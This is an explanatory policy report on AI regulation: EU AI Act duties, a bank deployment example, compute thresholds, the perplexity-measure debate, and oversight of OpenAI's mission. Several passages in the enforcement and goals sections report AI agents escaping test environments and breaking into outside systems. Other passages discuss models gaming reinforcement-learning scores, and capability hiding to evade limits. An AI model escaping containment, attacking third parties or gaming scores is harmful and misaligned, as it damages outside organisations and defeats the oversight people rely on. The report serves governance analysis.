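The details are in a Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. A developer can show that it complies with the Act by following the code or by another adequate means. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that signed the code. Meta declined to sign it that summer.

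Under the Code, a developer of a model with systemic risk sends the AI Office a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. It must update the report if something materially undermines that explanation. The Code's examples include further training, new tools and letting the model use more computing power for each answer, so its drafters clearly had later additions in mind. Signatories must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

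*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the developer decides whether a change is material. The AI Office can disagree, but only after it learns of the change. Boeing's engineers made the same kind of judgment about MCAS in June 2016. The six-monthly report limits how long a mistaken judgment can go unnoticed, though a model can change a lot in six months.

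### When another firm changes the model

A firm that modifies somebody else's model could in principle take on all the duties of a developer. The guidelines reserve this for changes that make a significant difference to the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the European Commission compares the computing used for the change with the computing used to train the original. If the original took C operations, the firm becomes the provider of a new model, in the Act's language, when its own training exceeds

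C / 3

The firm often will not know C, because developers tend to keep it secret. If the firm cannot estimate C, it uses a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For other general-purpose models, it uses a third of 10^23, the level above which the Commission normally considers a model general-purpose.

The fallback can be much stricter than the main rule. If a developer used 5 × 10^26 operations to train the original model, a third of that is about 1.7 × 10^26, or 50 times the fallback figure. A firm that knows how much compute the original model used may therefore avoid duties that a firm without that information would face for the same work.

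A firm that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model has systemic risk, the firm must also notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties.

Few firms will cross the threshold of a third of the original model's training compute. The guidelines say that few modifications currently do, and call the test "primarily forward-looking". Most fine-tuning uses far less, and tools and agent software count as zero because they need no training, however much they improve the model. The threshold is only indicative, so the AI Office could argue that a smaller change was significant, but it would first need to know about the change.

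The Commission had reason to choose such a crude measure, since a small firm can add up the computing power it used more easily than it can prove that its modified model is no more dangerous than the original. A low threshold would also have turned thousands of businesses that adapt models for dentists or accountants into regulated AI developers.

### A model inside a bank

Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^26 operations, so it is presumed to pose systemic risk under the Act. A software firm fine-tunes it on banking documents using 10^23 operations, or 0.1 percent of the original compute. The firm then connects it to a bank's customer records and payment system and sells the bank the result.

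| Who must tell | Whom | What | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | AI Office | That the model meets the systemic-risk threshold; serious incidents; technical documents on request | Now |
| Developer | Software firm | The model's abilities and limits, acceptable uses, and how to connect it | Now |
| Software firm | AI Office | Nothing about the fine-tuning or the payment tool | – |
| Software firm | Bank | Instructions and known risks, if the system assesses people's credit | December 2027 |
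| Bank | Software firm, then the authorities | Serious incidents, if the system assesses people's credit | December 2027 |
| Software firm or bank | Developer | Nothing, unless a contract requires it | – |

The software firm's fine-tuning uses far less than a third of the compute that trained the original model, so the firm does not become the provider of a new model. It does provide an AI system, the finished tool, and its duties in that role still depend on what the tool is for. Assessing whether a person can repay a loan is on the high-risk list. Moving money between accounts probably is not, although a mistake could empty an account. If the firm sells the tool for answering staff questions and the bank starts using it to judge loan applicants, the bank takes on a provider's duties for a high-risk system.

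Most of those duties have not started. In July 2026 the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, its first substantive amendment to the Act. It moved the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the postponed uses. The amendment also bans, from 2 December 2026, AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

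Banking law covers part of the gap, since EU banks must report major computer incidents to their financial supervisors. The supervisors would learn that payments had gone wrong, but they might not learn that the model was the cause or that other banks were using it.

The developer may not learn this either. It has to assess the model's risks for as long as the model is in use, but the Act does not require the software firm to tell it that the model has been given control of payments. The developer must keep its documentation for the firm up to date, but it can do that without warning the firm before changing the model. A careful bank would require both kinds of notice in its contracts.

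How the bank fine-tuned the model also matters. Many developers let customers fine-tune models through an online service while the weights stay on the developers' computers. The guidelines suggest that control of the weights may help determine who made the modification. If the developer is considered to have made it, the bank's version is legally part of the original model, and the developer must assess its risks too. A developer could then be responsible for thousands of variants that it has never examined individually.

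The amendment also changed who supervises the finished tool. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the AI Office now has exclusive responsibility when the same company or group made both the model and the system. An independent firm built the banking tool, so a national authority oversees the tool while the AI Office oversees the model. If the model's developer had built the tool, the AI Office could examine both. A national authority that cannot get the information it needs about the model can ask the AI Office for it. Under the Act's 2024 text, reproduced by DATUREX GmbH, the Office has up to 30 days to supply that information, and a payment agent could do a lot of damage in that time.

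### The case for regulating only uses

When France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for models in 2023, they argued that the risk lies in how people apply AI and not in the technology itself. There are good reasons for this view. A bank's supervisor understands lending better than the AI Office does. Duties on a model also raise costs for everyone who uses it, including the many people who use it only to check their spelling. *Social Control of Technological Risks* found that rules aimed at earlier versatile technologies tended to be ineffective.

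The trouble is that the bank cannot inspect the model. It sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back, while the weights, training data and test results stay with the developer. The bank can and should try the tool on its own loan files, but a trial of reasonable size will miss rare faults. If the model makes a certain serious error once in 100,000 answers, the chance that a trial of 1,000 answers reveals it is

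1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.01

or 1 percent. Across a large bank's millions of transactions, the error would occur regularly. Thousands of customers would each have to repeat tests that the developer could run once, with better access. A law about uses also does little to stop a criminal, who will ignore it.

Wilf-Townsend adds that AI companies are a sensible target for regulation today because they both understand their models best and control what goes into them. With continual learning, that understanding and control could belong to different parties. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination, a software company retrains the model for insurers, and an insurance agent then uses the tool in a way that gradually teaches it to discriminate. The agent caused the harm but could not have tested for it, and the developer, which had the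 ability to test, never had that version. The software company might be the best one to hold liable, since it knew both the industry and the tool, but it too would have to keep monitoring the tool after the sale. That could mean reading what customers type, which raises privacy problems.

So the argument about expertise supports regulating developers only while customers use roughly the model that the developer tested. That is already doubtful when the model is used with payment tools and agent software. The developer knows the model and the software firm knows what it has connected to it, so the law has to require someone to combine that knowledge.

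### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model to test it, and order a developer to reduce a risk. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

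The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* lists their subjects as cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The AI Office also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for firms that build on other companies' models. The software firm in the bank example can use that channel to report a problem with the model, but is not required to.

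The Act's first real test concerns events before any sale. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model reached the internet during tests and broke into the systems of three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The requests cover outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

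In early December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open that month or in January, but a Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The AI Office may lack the staff for many such cases. Before its powers took effect, 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resources of its enforcement.

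The AI Office may also lack the legal authority to act before a model goes on sale. The Act exempts research, and its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. Lawyers have therefore questioned whether the Act covers accidents during testing. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's life begins with the first large training run, and so does the duty to assess its risks. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. If the court reads the research exemption broadly, the AI Office could not use its powers until a model went on sale, even if the model was already dangerous in the laboratory.

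## Compute thresholds: using training size to see what is coming

The EU AI Act imposes heavier duties once a developer has used more than 10^25 operations to train a model. Lawmakers counted operations because the size of a training run is one of the few things a developer knows about a model before it exists, and for several years it was also a fair guide to how capable the model would be. A regulator told about a planned run could therefore form some idea of the model months before anyone could test it.

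### Scaling laws

Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of text, and software adjusts the model's weights to improve the predictions. The loss measures how wrong the predictions are on average.

In 2020 Jared Kaplan, a physicist who later co-founded Anthropic, and colleagues described how loss falls as developers add parameters (another word for weights), training text and computing power. The decline is remarkably smooth, as *Scaling Laws*, a textbook chapter on the subject, explains. On a chart with logarithmic axes it is close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude. A line of that kind is a power law:

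L ∝ C^(−a)

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute and a is a small constant. If a were 0.05, using 10 times the compute would multiply the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Another tenfold increase would bring the loss to about 0.79 of the original. Each step uses ten times as much compute as the one before and lowers the loss by slightly less, but the developer can predict the gain. It trains a series of small models, draws a line through their results and extends the line to the size it wants to build.

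Scaling laws predict a model's loss, not what it will be able to do. A developer can be confident that its next model will predict text 5 percent better without knowing whether it will be able to find security flaws. Developers also extrapolate scores on standard tests, but for some tests the errors are much larger than for loss. Still, a regulator could learn something from the size of a training run as long as bigger runs generally produced more capable models.

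### Counting the operations

A standard approximation for pretraining compute is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. To predict one token, the computer performs about 2 operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about 4 more. Some models use only part of their parameters on each token, and for those N counts only the part in use.

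Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24

This is just under the EU's threshold. With about 24 trillion tokens, the same model would cross it. The developer has to choose N and D before training starts, so it can calculate the total months in advance. A company that rents out the chips can estimate the total without seeing the model, using the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second (an invented but realistic figure), the run takes about 18 days.

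| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | What crossing it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (October 2023) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government on current and planned training, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notice to the Commission within two weeks, and the duties for models with systemic risk | In force |
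| California's SB 53 | 10^26, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | A public report at release and reports of serious incidents; more for companies with revenue above $500 million | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Similar duties for large developers | Takes effect in January 2027 |

None of these rules requires developers to get permission before training a model. A threshold is a simple filter that spares the great majority of developers any paperwork and helps officials decide which models to examine. In the EU, a developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it that does.

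Officials came closest to seeing the next step in advance under the American order, because developers had to report planned training. The EU gives developers two weeks to notify officials after a model meets the threshold or after they learn that it will, so this notice can also arrive before training ends. California's public report is due only at release.

### More ability from the same training run

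*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) points out that most of these laws assume larger pretraining runs are the way to make AI more capable. By 2025, developers had found several other ways to do this.

One was reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model attempts tasks, software scores the attempts, and the model is adjusted to favor whatever led to high scores. OpenAI used it heavily to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The EU and California both count the operations used in reinforcement learning toward their thresholds. But for a time, each operation improved a model's abilities more in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, so models could no longer be ranked correctly by total compute. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute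 than the older GPT-4.5. Yet GPT-5 set a record on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

Computing at the time of use is harder for a threshold to handle. A reasoning model often does better the longer it works on a question. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, drew on earlier research in which spending ten times as much computing on an answer often helped as much as enlarging pretraining 3 to 10 times. A value in between gives Ord's rule of thumb, with each quantity in powers of ten:

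effective size = pretraining size + 0.7 × extra computing at use

In Ord's example, a developer trains a model with 10^24 operations and then gives it 10,000 times the usual computing per answer. Since 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, the model performs roughly like one trained with 10^27 operations. By the same rule, the 70-billion-parameter model above would need about twice its usual computing per answer to perform like a model trained at the EU's threshold, and about 50 times as much to match one trained at the American threshold.

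The rule holds only for some tasks, such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the answer. Many techniques also stop helping beyond a certain limit, although Ord noted that developers were raising that limit quickly. Heavy computing at the time of use also gives regulators longer to study a new model before it is widely used. If each answer takes 100 times as much computing, the developer's chips can run only 1 percent as many copies of the model at once.

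Lawmakers could add computing at the time of use to the total, but the total would then depend on what each customer asked the model to do. Ord suggested a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 for models that developers have trained to benefit from long reasoning. That would cover the model in the example, but the rule would be more complicated and its boundary less certain.

Distillation transfers ability from a large model to a small one by training the small model to imitate the large one's answers. Suppose the small model has 8 billion parameters and trains on 2 trillion tokens of such answers. By the formula, that takes 9.6 × 10^22 operations, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold. Under the Act's preamble, the computing used to generate artificial training text also counts. If the large model has 400 billion parameters and uses 2 operations per parameter for each token it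 writes, this adds 1.6 × 10^24 operations. The total is still only about a sixth of the threshold, although the small model may have learned many of the abilities that made the large one worth regulating.

New York's legislature anticipated this problem in the bill it passed in June 2025, which also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the computing for the distillation cost more than $5 million. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's.

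Ord was most concerned about developers distilling a model into its own successor. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, this way. A basic model suggested promising moves, and a search program used these suggestions to examine thousands of continuations. The combination played better than the model alone, but slowly. DeepMind had it play 25,000 games against itself, trained the model to predict the moves the combination would choose, and repeated the process with the improved model. A language model could in principle reason at length, learn to reach the same answers quickly, and then reason at length from that higher starting point. Ord thought this might lead to explosive growth in ability. A compute threshold gives little warning of such growth, because once a model has crossed it, further improvement triggers nothing new.

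Better algorithms and data weaken a threshold more gradually. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, they found that better data helped as much as using 12 times the compute, and better models as much as using 3.7 times. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about one forty-fourth of the compute needed in 2019 to get the same result.

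Frontier runs are millions of times larger than these experiments, and the gain may differ at that size. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some methods that help very little in small runs help a great deal in large ones. Either way, the models that fall below a fixed threshold get more capable every year. Computing also gets cheaper, so the threshold starts to cover firms nowhere near the frontier. The Commission can adjust the EU's threshold without new legislation, but to choose a better one it needs to know how fast algorithms are improving, which developers know best.

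### Perplexity: measuring the model instead of the effort

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that developers and safety standards track a different measure, how well an AI model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. OpenAI published its own record to start this tracking, although doing so showed competitors where it stood.

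Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and notes what probability it assigned to "chocolate". After doing this for every token in a test text, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages them. The average is the loss, and perplexity is its exponential:

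loss = −(1/n) × (ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pn)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model assigned probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 to the correct tokens in a three-token text, its loss would be about 0.77 and its perplexity about 2.15. Its average uncertainty would be roughly that of a choice among 2.15 equally likely tokens.

The test text must be new to the model, because a model can score well on familiar text by remembering it. OpenAI uses part of its own private code. OpenAI staff quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on that model, had already called the codebase their best test and joked that a model is its loss on that codebase. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics at about 0.76. Pachocki expects further major abilities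 between 0.70 and 0.68, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.

Perplexity has an advantage over compute as a measure because it reflects better algorithms and data as well as larger training runs. However, it gives regulators less warning. They can count the chips for a run before it begins, but perplexity can only be forecast until the developer has trained the model.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the published record, which covers 13 models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the old rate and about five months at the new one.

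On LessWrong, *gw's Shortform* (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to enlarge its pretraining runs for two years, then put two years of accumulated research into one model around March 2026 and had spare computing power to scale up several more times. If so, the steep stretch is partly catching up and may not last. The curve's shape could also come from how OpenAI measured it, a possibility that Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) attributes to Ord but doubts. OpenAI acknowledges that it has little test text, and it changed its tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

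OpenAI's engineers are in a position to know which explanation is right. The Rupture Brief reports that the company had privately tracked the measure since at least 2019, long before anyone else had the numbers. The break in the trend came nine months before OpenAI published it.

### The forecasts of early 2025

In early 2025, Ord and Caputo both took seriously reports that progress from pretraining was slowing, and Caputo described the approach as possibly "hitting a wall". That fairly described OpenAI in this period. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that the loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

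Even so, Epoch AI found that the best score on the Capabilities Index grew almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, and that the speedup began roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning took off. A regulator watching only pretraining would have concluded that progress had stalled just as it sped up, so Ord and Caputo were right that thresholds based on pretraining were losing their value.

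They were less right that pretraining had hit a wall. Pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3 in early 2026, and the gains since then have been large. Ord had allowed for this, suggesting that reasoning models might revive pretraining by writing or selecting better training text. Ord's worry about computing at the time of use has proved only partly right. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* argues that most of developers' recent gains probably did not come from raising the cost of each answer to unsustainable levels. A rule about models can still cover whatever gains are in the model itself.

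OpenAI's chart leaves out training compute, the number that would help most with judging the thresholds. Raschka wanted to see the same losses plotted against it. That plot would show how much of the recent improvement came from bigger runs, which are all a threshold can detect, and how much came from better methods.

### Kaplan's objections

On 4 December Anthropic replied to OpenAI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's own curve, but found three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss.

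The measure misses reinforcement learning entirely. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) includes the following figures from Kaplan's reply. The scores are from Anthropic's internal capability index, where higher is better.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

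GPT-4.5 was the best of the four at predicting text but only the third most capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress perplexity misses by comparing the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models on Epoch AI's index with the perplexity of their base models. At any given perplexity, newer models gained 6.9 points a year, or 52 percent of the 13.3 points by which the best open models improved. If that carries over to the leading companies' private models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, perplexity would capture only about half of their progress.

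The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that developers can shift the number, even unintentionally, by changing how they train a model or format the test. Davidmanheim (2026) observes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic divides text into more tokens than OpenAI does. Suppose one company's tokeniser cuts a passage into 100 tokens and its model has an average loss of 0.90 per token, for a total of 90. Another company's model predicts the passage equally well, with the same total loss, but its tokeniser produces 130 tokens. Its average loss is then 0.69, which looks like an enormous lead.

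Dividing the total by the number of characters instead of tokens fixes this problem. The companies also test on different private code, so outsiders can currently compare only how steeply the curves fall. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an independent body could fairly easily assemble one test text for everybody. But that text would still resemble some models' training data more than others'. Ivanov's results are reassuring here, since perplexities on code, web pages and other text mostly rose and fell together.

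Deliberate cheating is harder to rule out. Larsen and colleagues describe a model that never produces the letter Z. It gives a probability of zero to any token containing one, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so its perplexity is infinite however capable it is. A company could use a subtler version of this to stay on the permitted side of a limit. To catch it, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and might also have to retrain the model briefly to reveal what the company had hidden.

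The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. A model trained on scores can learn to get high scores in ways its developer did not intend. Larsen and colleagues accept that a cap on perplexity would be incomplete but would still welcome one as part of a larger set of rules. Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, including overall ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

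Much of this dispute concerns limits. A regulator that only wants to know what is coming can use a flawed measure more safely, because a company has little reason to distort a number that has no consequences for it. The company gains a reason when a bad result can stop a training run. This incentive resembles the ratchet effect, in which firms hide their abilities to avoid stricter terms.

### Unknown plans and unpredictable results

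Compute thresholds and perplexity both mix two problems that need different remedies. One is that the regulator does not know what the developer plans to do, and the other is that the developer does not know what its plan will produce.

Disclosure can solve the problem of unknown plans. Before a large run, a developer knows how many parameters and tokens it intends to use, how much reinforcement learning will follow and what loss its small trial models predict. It could put all of this in a one- or two-page notice. The United States ended the federal duty to report planned training when it revoked its order. Developers notify the EU once per model, and under the Commission's guidelines a far more capable later version can still count as the same model. A fuller notice would also let officials check the developer's forecasts. If the loss turned out much lower than predicted, they would have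 reason to ask what had changed.

No notice could have listed the abilities that followed. Pachocki writes "I don't know what those capabilities will be" about the abilities that may appear as loss approaches 0.68, and adds that developers may not be testing for them yet. A regulator with OpenAI's full record in January 2026 could have learned from the company that the next models would predict code better, but not which open problems in mathematics they would solve.

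To see what is coming, somebody has to test the model while it is improving. A rule could require tests each time the pretraining loss falls by a set amount, which would tie reviews to progress instead of the calendar. If that amount were 0.02, the developer would have tested about every 11 months at the pace of 2022 to 2025, and would have to test about every seven weeks at the pace since February 2026. Reinforcement learning does not change the pretraining loss, so it would need its own testing schedule.

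## OpenAI's stated goals: what regulators can learn about a developer's aims

Officials can learn from advance notice of a training run what a developer will do next, but not what it is ultimately trying to build. An official who sees ChatGPT as a consumer service will ask whether it gives bad medical advice or harms children. If OpenAI is also using similar models to automate AI research, the official should ask what those models do inside the company, who supervises them and how soon they will help produce a more capable successor.

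Kwon and Casper explain why outsiders struggle to answer such questions. The models a company uses internally often have fewer safeguards and more access than those it sells, and some may be able to launch training runs. No customers review or complain about these internal models, yet they influence what the company can sell later. A regulator may therefore have little besides the developer's stated aims to help it decide where to look. OpenAI is a useful test case because it has published its aims since its founding, and because two state officials have legal power over its purpose.

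### From a nonprofit laboratory to an automated researcher

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, without needing to earn a financial return. When it had about 60 staff, OpenAI described its aim more specifically on its website, as building safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) and spreading the benefits as widely and evenly as possible.

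In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". An official who wanted to test for AGI would first have to decide which work counts and how to measure it. OpenAI also expected to need substantial resources and to publish less of its research as safety and security concerns grew. It promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival, and to help it, if that rival came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years.

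OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019. Brockman and Sutskever, two of its founders, explained in *The OpenAI Mission* that OpenAI needed to raise more capital to build AGI.

In October 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman announced that the company aimed to build an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

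OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had reached the first target. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. These details make the claim more believable, but OpenAI set the target, wrote the definition and did the measuring.

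The same post discusses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. OpenAI wrote that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely. The company wants the law to require AI companies to publicly track their progress towards it.

### The officials who supervise the mission

Most regulators have no say in a company's purpose. State attorneys general do have a say in OpenAI's, because they supervise nonprofits and a nonprofit controls OpenAI's business. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, where the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general also has authority because OpenAI operates and holds charitable assets there.

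In 2024 OpenAI planned a restructuring that would have ended its nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, investigated. After they intervened, OpenAI proposed to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and to leave the nonprofit in control. In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object.

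Jennings examined whether safety would come before profit and whether the nonprofit would keep control and get a fair deal, including access to OpenAI's technology. The Delaware office hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser for the review. Its announcement does not mention a technical adviser.

Under conditions set by the attorneys general, the nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and the company must have the same mission as the nonprofit. On safety and security issues, directors may consider only the mission, not the interests of shareholders. The nonprofit's safety committee can stop a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

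The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) also requires an annual public report on progress towards OpenAI's mission. Senior company staff must be available to meet Attorney General Rob Bonta's office every quarter. The memorandum requires advance notice of certain changes too, nearly all of them corporate.

| What OpenAI might do | Must it notify California first under the agreement? |
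|---|---|
| Change the company's legal mission | Yes, 21 days before |
| Move its headquarters out of California | Yes, 21 days before |
| Materially change the safety committee's powers | Yes, with no fixed period |
| Rewrite the principles in its Charter | No |
| Begin a much larger training run | No |
| Put AI agents to work on AI research | No |

The agreement gives California no right to test a model or see a training plan. Attorney General Bonta's office can hire experts at OpenAI's expense, but only to review the corporate changes that need 21 days' notice. According to the agreement, Bonta was "expressly and solely relying upon" what OpenAI had told the office. His promise not to object depends on OpenAI having left out nothing material, but that condition helps only if the office later learns of an omission.

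The nonprofit's safety committee can learn more about the technology than the attorneys general can, because its chair can attend the company's board meetings and receives the same safety information as the company's directors. The attorneys general therefore depend on people inside OpenAI, much as the FAA depended on Boeing employees who did its certification work. The chair has some separation from the company that those employees lacked, since the chair is not allowed to sit on the company's board.

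Critics doubt that the nonprofit is independent enough. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. A year after the agreement, the campaign website *OpenAI Report Card* counted 11 directors on the nonprofit's board, nine of whom also sat on the company's board and so had duties to both organisations. OpenAI was required to have two directors who sat only on the nonprofit's board, and it met that requirement when the safety researcher Paul Christiano joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline.

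### A contract that depended on AGI

For years, the term AGI had more legal effect through a private contract than through any regulation. Under the contract, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early investor, would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) points out that such a contract needs a more concrete definition of AGI than the one in OpenAI's Charter. In December 2024, a news report revealed that the companies had agreed in 2023 to define AGI as systems that could generate the maximum profits due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion.

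A profit figure would mislead a safety regulator about what a model can do, although it can settle a contract dispute. A model that automated research inside OpenAI might earn nothing directly, while a shopping assistant that can't do any research could earn billions.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Verification would have ended OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare AGI, and Microsoft had one to dispute it. The terms published by Microsoft (2025) gave governments no role. They gave Microsoft rights to research, including models OpenAI intended only for internal use. The two attorneys general's published conditions include no similar rights for the states.

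The panel's role did not last. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged. Two months later they amended the contract so that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied.

### The case for taking stated aims seriously

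One view is that stated aims are informative because money and staff follow them, and OpenAI's record gives this some support. In its Charter, OpenAI correctly predicted that it would raise large sums and become less open about its research. Altman announced the 2025 research targets along with plans to spend $1.4 trillion on computing. Less than a year later, OpenAI's researchers were using AI agents throughout the working day.

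Knowing a company's aim can also help an official predict how it will respond to a restriction. In August 2026, OpenAI limited work on its advanced Astra model because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for one type of training on Astra models fell by 59 percent. Researchers appear to have moved much of it to other models, where increased use offset about 85 percent of the fall. An official who watched only Astra would have seen a sharp slowdown, even though OpenAI's research programme as a whole was still using nearly as much computing power.

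OpenAI announced these targets almost nine months before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. An official who believed that OpenAI would soon rely on AI agents for research could have asked how the company contained them and who would notice if they escaped. The targets would not have revealed the weakness in OpenAI's testing environment, but they gave officials a reason to inspect it.

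### The case for ignoring them

The opposing view is that stated aims are promotional and change with circumstances. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI said building a product to cover its costs "would mean changing our focus" and that it would license its technology instead. It released ChatGPT three years later. An official who relied on the 2019 statement would not have prepared for a consumer service.

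OpenAI's other commitments have also changed. In 2023 it cited a cap on investors' returns and its promise to help a rival as evidence that its incentives were sound. The restructured company has no such cap. In April 2026 Altman published new principles that omit the promise to help a rival and mention AGI twice, compared with 12 times in the Charter, according to *OpenAI Rewrote Its Charter for a World That Already Changed* (2026). The old Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June, so an official could not easily tell which document guided the company. When OpenAI turned to recursive self-improvement that September, Willison (2026) suggested in *Research acceleration* that this was "their new AGI".

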